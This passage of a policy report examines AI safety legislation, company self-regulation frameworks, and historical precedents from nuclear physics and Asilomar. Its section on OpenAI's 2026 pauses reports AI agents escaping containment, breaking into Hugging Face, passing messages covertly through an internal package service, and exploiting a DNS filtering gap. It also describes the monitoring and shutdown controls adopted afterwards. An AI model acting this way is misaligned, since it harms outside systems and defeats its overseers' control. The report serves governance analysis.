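| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | – |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
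| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU general-purpose rules | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | May 2025 | Not by November 2026 | – | Over 18 months |

A year is a long time in AI, and that figure understates California's delay because SB 53 built on the arguments over SB 1047. Counting from SB 1047, the state took 23 months to get a frontier safety law. The EU figure overstates the delay, because the original proposal did not contain the rules that later applied to models like GPT-4. Legislators added those rules during the process, so its slowness at least let them respond to a new technology.

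Much of the wait came after lawmakers had decided. More than half of the RAISE Act's 22 months fall between Hochul's signature and the date the law takes effect. The EU gave companies another year after its AI Act was final. Companies need some time to prepare, but a long preparation period is a choice, and several companies lobbied to make it longer. Companies can't fairly cite all of that delay as proof that legislatures are slow.

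How quickly a law goes out of date also matters. SB 53 has each company write its own testing procedures, which it can revise as its models change, instead of listing required tests. A state department also recommends updates to the law's definitions every year. This makes the law more durable but lets companies decide how demanding their tests are. A law with fixed tests would be harder to evade but would need replacing sooner.

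The claim that law is too slow is strongest for sudden dangers, because an agency can respond to them faster than a legislature can. But the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic's models only because Congress had passed an export control law years earlier, so the better way to handle sudden dangers may be to give an agency clear powers in advance.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

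The most common charge against companies that support regulation is that they want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that such rules are more likely when lawmakers rush, because they then turn to the dominant companies for the expertise they lack.

The experts in the 2024 interviews were less worried about this. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One of those experts thought AI companies had not yet earned enough from their products to make it a goal. Another said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Ball also writes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

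Companies' requests mostly support this view. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, even though they could have afforded to comply with it more easily than any startup. In New York and Europe, large developers mostly tried to weaken or delay the rules.

The final texts also leave out most small companies. California's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. If such a company had to pay for the $1 million audit that Green-Lowe described, the audit would cost at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would not have to pay for one.

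The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are a better example of the problem, because they apply to companies of any size. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the required quality management system could cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000. That is about 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes €2 million a year, but less than 0.002 percent for one that makes €20 billion. The Act lets small companies use simpler procedures, which should lower the cost, but the difference is still large. Critics who want to protect startups therefore have more reason to worry about these rules than about frontier safety laws.

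Because SB 53's strictest duties apply only above a revenue threshold, Safe Superintelligence, which deliberately sells nothing, could train an extremely powerful model and still avoid them. Anthropic's June framework would close this gap by also covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would help Anthropic by bringing a competitor under the law, but that competitor's model could be just as dangerous as Anthropic's.

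## What self-regulation has delivered when technologists stayed out

Self-regulation means rules that companies or researchers set and enforce for themselves, without legal compulsion. Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the public depended mostly on such rules at every American frontier company. The companies had made many promises, but no earlier American statute set safety rules for training or releasing frontier models. If Safe Superintelligence avoids SB 53's strictest duties, the public will still depend mostly on the company's own rules.

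### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

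At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By that September, four companies had published frameworks and another 13 had promised to publish theirs before a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

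| Promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody has the job | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mostly the companies themselves | No penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly company leaders, with some outside reviewers | Bad publicity and, since 2026, possible fines in California for the largest developers |

### Did they keep their word?

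*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its systems. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

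The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Google 77 percent, while Apple scored 13 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in its summary but 22.9 percent in its results. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two thirds, and even if the other five had all scored two thirds, the average would have been only 21 percent.

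A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. High scores can mislead too, since eight companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they didn't make models that produce any. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

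*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Mistral, which had signed in Seoul, was not among the twelve. The median score was 18 percent, with scores ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Because competitors had already written much better rules, it is harder to blame the low scores on how new the field is.

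Anthropic's scores of 80 percent in one study and 34 percent in the other are compatible, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for reasonable steps toward vague promises, while Stelling and colleagues wanted precise commitments that an outsider could check. The stricter standard is partly their own, since one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal it was based on. They graded documents, so a company with careful staff but a badly written framework would have scored poorly.

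The frameworks are weakest on independent checks. Seven of the twelve did not mention internal audits. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. None included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

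SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable for the largest developers, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A framework is hard to violate if it says only that the company "may consider" pausing.

### Promises that got weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. In February 2025 one of them, xAI, committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but changed this to "may" as well.

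Google DeepMind's earlier safety policy listed a warning sign: AI speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version dropped the number and the dates. It also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, and it let the company defend a release by arguing that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models.

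That last change could weaken the whole industry's standards. Suppose three companies each promise to release nothing more than 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available. If each in turn releases a model at its limit, the accepted level of risk rises by 33 percent without any company breaking its promise.

Anthropic gave up more when version 3 of its policy removed a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, even if nobody else paused. Anthropic published a long explanation, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their changes, so outsiders could at least judge its reasons. The change also fits Amodei's argument for legislation. In the two-company example, a company that spends on safety while its rival does not earns 4 instead of 6, and a promise to pause alone could cost far more. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the old promise, though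 a licensed certifier might be able to enforce one like it under Ball's proposal.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best recent evidence for self-regulation comes from OpenAI, which stopped work on its most capable models in September 2026 after a containment failure. It had already tightened its rules that summer. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents that should have been separate had communicated by using an internal service for storing software packages as a message board. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

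OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The company was also now monitoring all training and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. This took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a substantial commitment of resources to safety. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

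OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it announced that day tightened its rules, unlike those at xAI and Google DeepMind. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its new model Astra in the framework's highest category for hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards and so affected how the company handled a valuable product.

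OpenAI's August rules were first seriously tested on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The rules seem to have allowed only 30 minutes.

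OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. Its rivals did not have to stop, and President Trump was not asking OpenAI to. He told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company that cared only about winning the race would probably have repaired the filter and continued.

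The controls it adopted afterwards go well beyond repairing the filter. In October OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the full system. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the main measures:

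- Three layers of isolation separate models in training from the internet, and OpenAI has its strongest models keep trying to break through them.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job and alerts security staff.
- A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room itself fails, the output stops too.
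- A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it in their ordinary work, and another before its public release.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop, so they do not shorten the time people take to give it. Automatic shutdown matters more in a case like September's, but it failed then. The rule against internet access applies only to research. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code.

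### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could verify more about the incidents than about the pause. Hugging Face knew someone had broken into its systems. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation of the July incident, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on it. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, the Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that they had not obtained any nonpublic information there. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report when Condon wrote.

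The pause left much less evidence outside the company. OpenAI later dated it from September 20 but did not announce it until September 25. OpenAI wrote in its incident report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so other models may have kept training for part of those 11 days. Outsiders could not see which computers were idle. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, which was confidence in its additional safeguards.

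An inspector could check many of the new controls, for example by ordering a test shutdown and timing it. Until someone outside the company does this, the public has mainly OpenAI's word that the controls work. Its disclosures deserve some credit because they included embarrassing details, such as the two and a half hours.

It is also doubtful that this was pure self-regulation. Lawmakers were pressing the laboratories to slow down, SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI had already written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law. OpenAI also does not present its own controls as a substitute for legislation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had paused. In October it published *Democratic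 governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to "enact safety and security requirements."

### The atomic scientists in Congress

Physicists tried self-regulation before politics. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other researchers to keep new results on nuclear fission secret so that Nazi Germany could not use them. The voluntary ban failed at first because one leading laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, would not join and published its results.

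After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have let military officers hold top positions in a new atomic agency and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. May at first allowed only one day of hearings.

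Scientists from the wartime laboratories at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to stop the May-Johnson bill. They gave interviews, explained nuclear physics to members of Congress, and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They also helped Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced a rival bill for civilian control that December. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had at first supported the May-Johnson bill, so Congress heard famous physicists disagree, as California legislators later heard famous AI researchers disagree about SB 1047.

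The scientists won their main demand in August 1946, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. If the scientists had stayed out of politics, Congress might well have passed the May-Johnson bill within weeks.

The scientists also lost a good deal. The final law gave the military a formal liaison committee, kept strict secrecy, and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures meant to harm the country. Many of them had also hoped for international control of atomic weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan. Civilian control did not slow weapons production, and the American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

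The comparison with AI companies fails on ownership. The government already owned the bombs, the factories and the uranium, so the scientists were arguing about which officials should control them. They had no shares that would lose value under a stricter law, whereas an AI company that lobbies is trying to influence rules for its own property. Researchers such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, are closer to the scientists, though they have far less control over the technology than their former employers.

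### The biologists at Asilomar

The biologists who developed gene splicing are a better precedent for self-regulation. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying kinds of gene splicing. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines. As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work,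 with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, about two years after the letter. A university laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal money, so the biologists' rules now had an enforcer. Several members of Congress wanted a law that would also cover private companies. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, which failed in 1977 and 1978, and NIH began to relax its rules soon afterwards. The experiments the biologists had feared have caused no known epidemic or other disaster.

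The biologists gave up months of research and lost some public trust. Critics objected that scientists had decided for everyone else, and that the meeting had avoided biological weapons and human genetic engineering. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and the city later passed its own ordinance. Competition also strained the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones, and the Senate held a hearing after the magazine *Science* revealed what had happened.

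AI companies would find this hard to copy. The biologists paused before anyone had reported harm, and the whole field took part, while OpenAI paused alone after its models had broken into another company's systems. Few biologists had money at stake in 1974, and most depended on one public funder. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so no single agency can enforce good conduct by threatening to withhold a grant.

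The biologists could also test their fears. Experiments showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, which gave NIH a reason to relax the rules. AI developers can test a model too, but the next one may have abilities the last one lacked, so a good result may not apply to it. The biologists also took part in politics. They asked a federal agency for rules, then lobbied Congress to leave those rules in the agency's hands.
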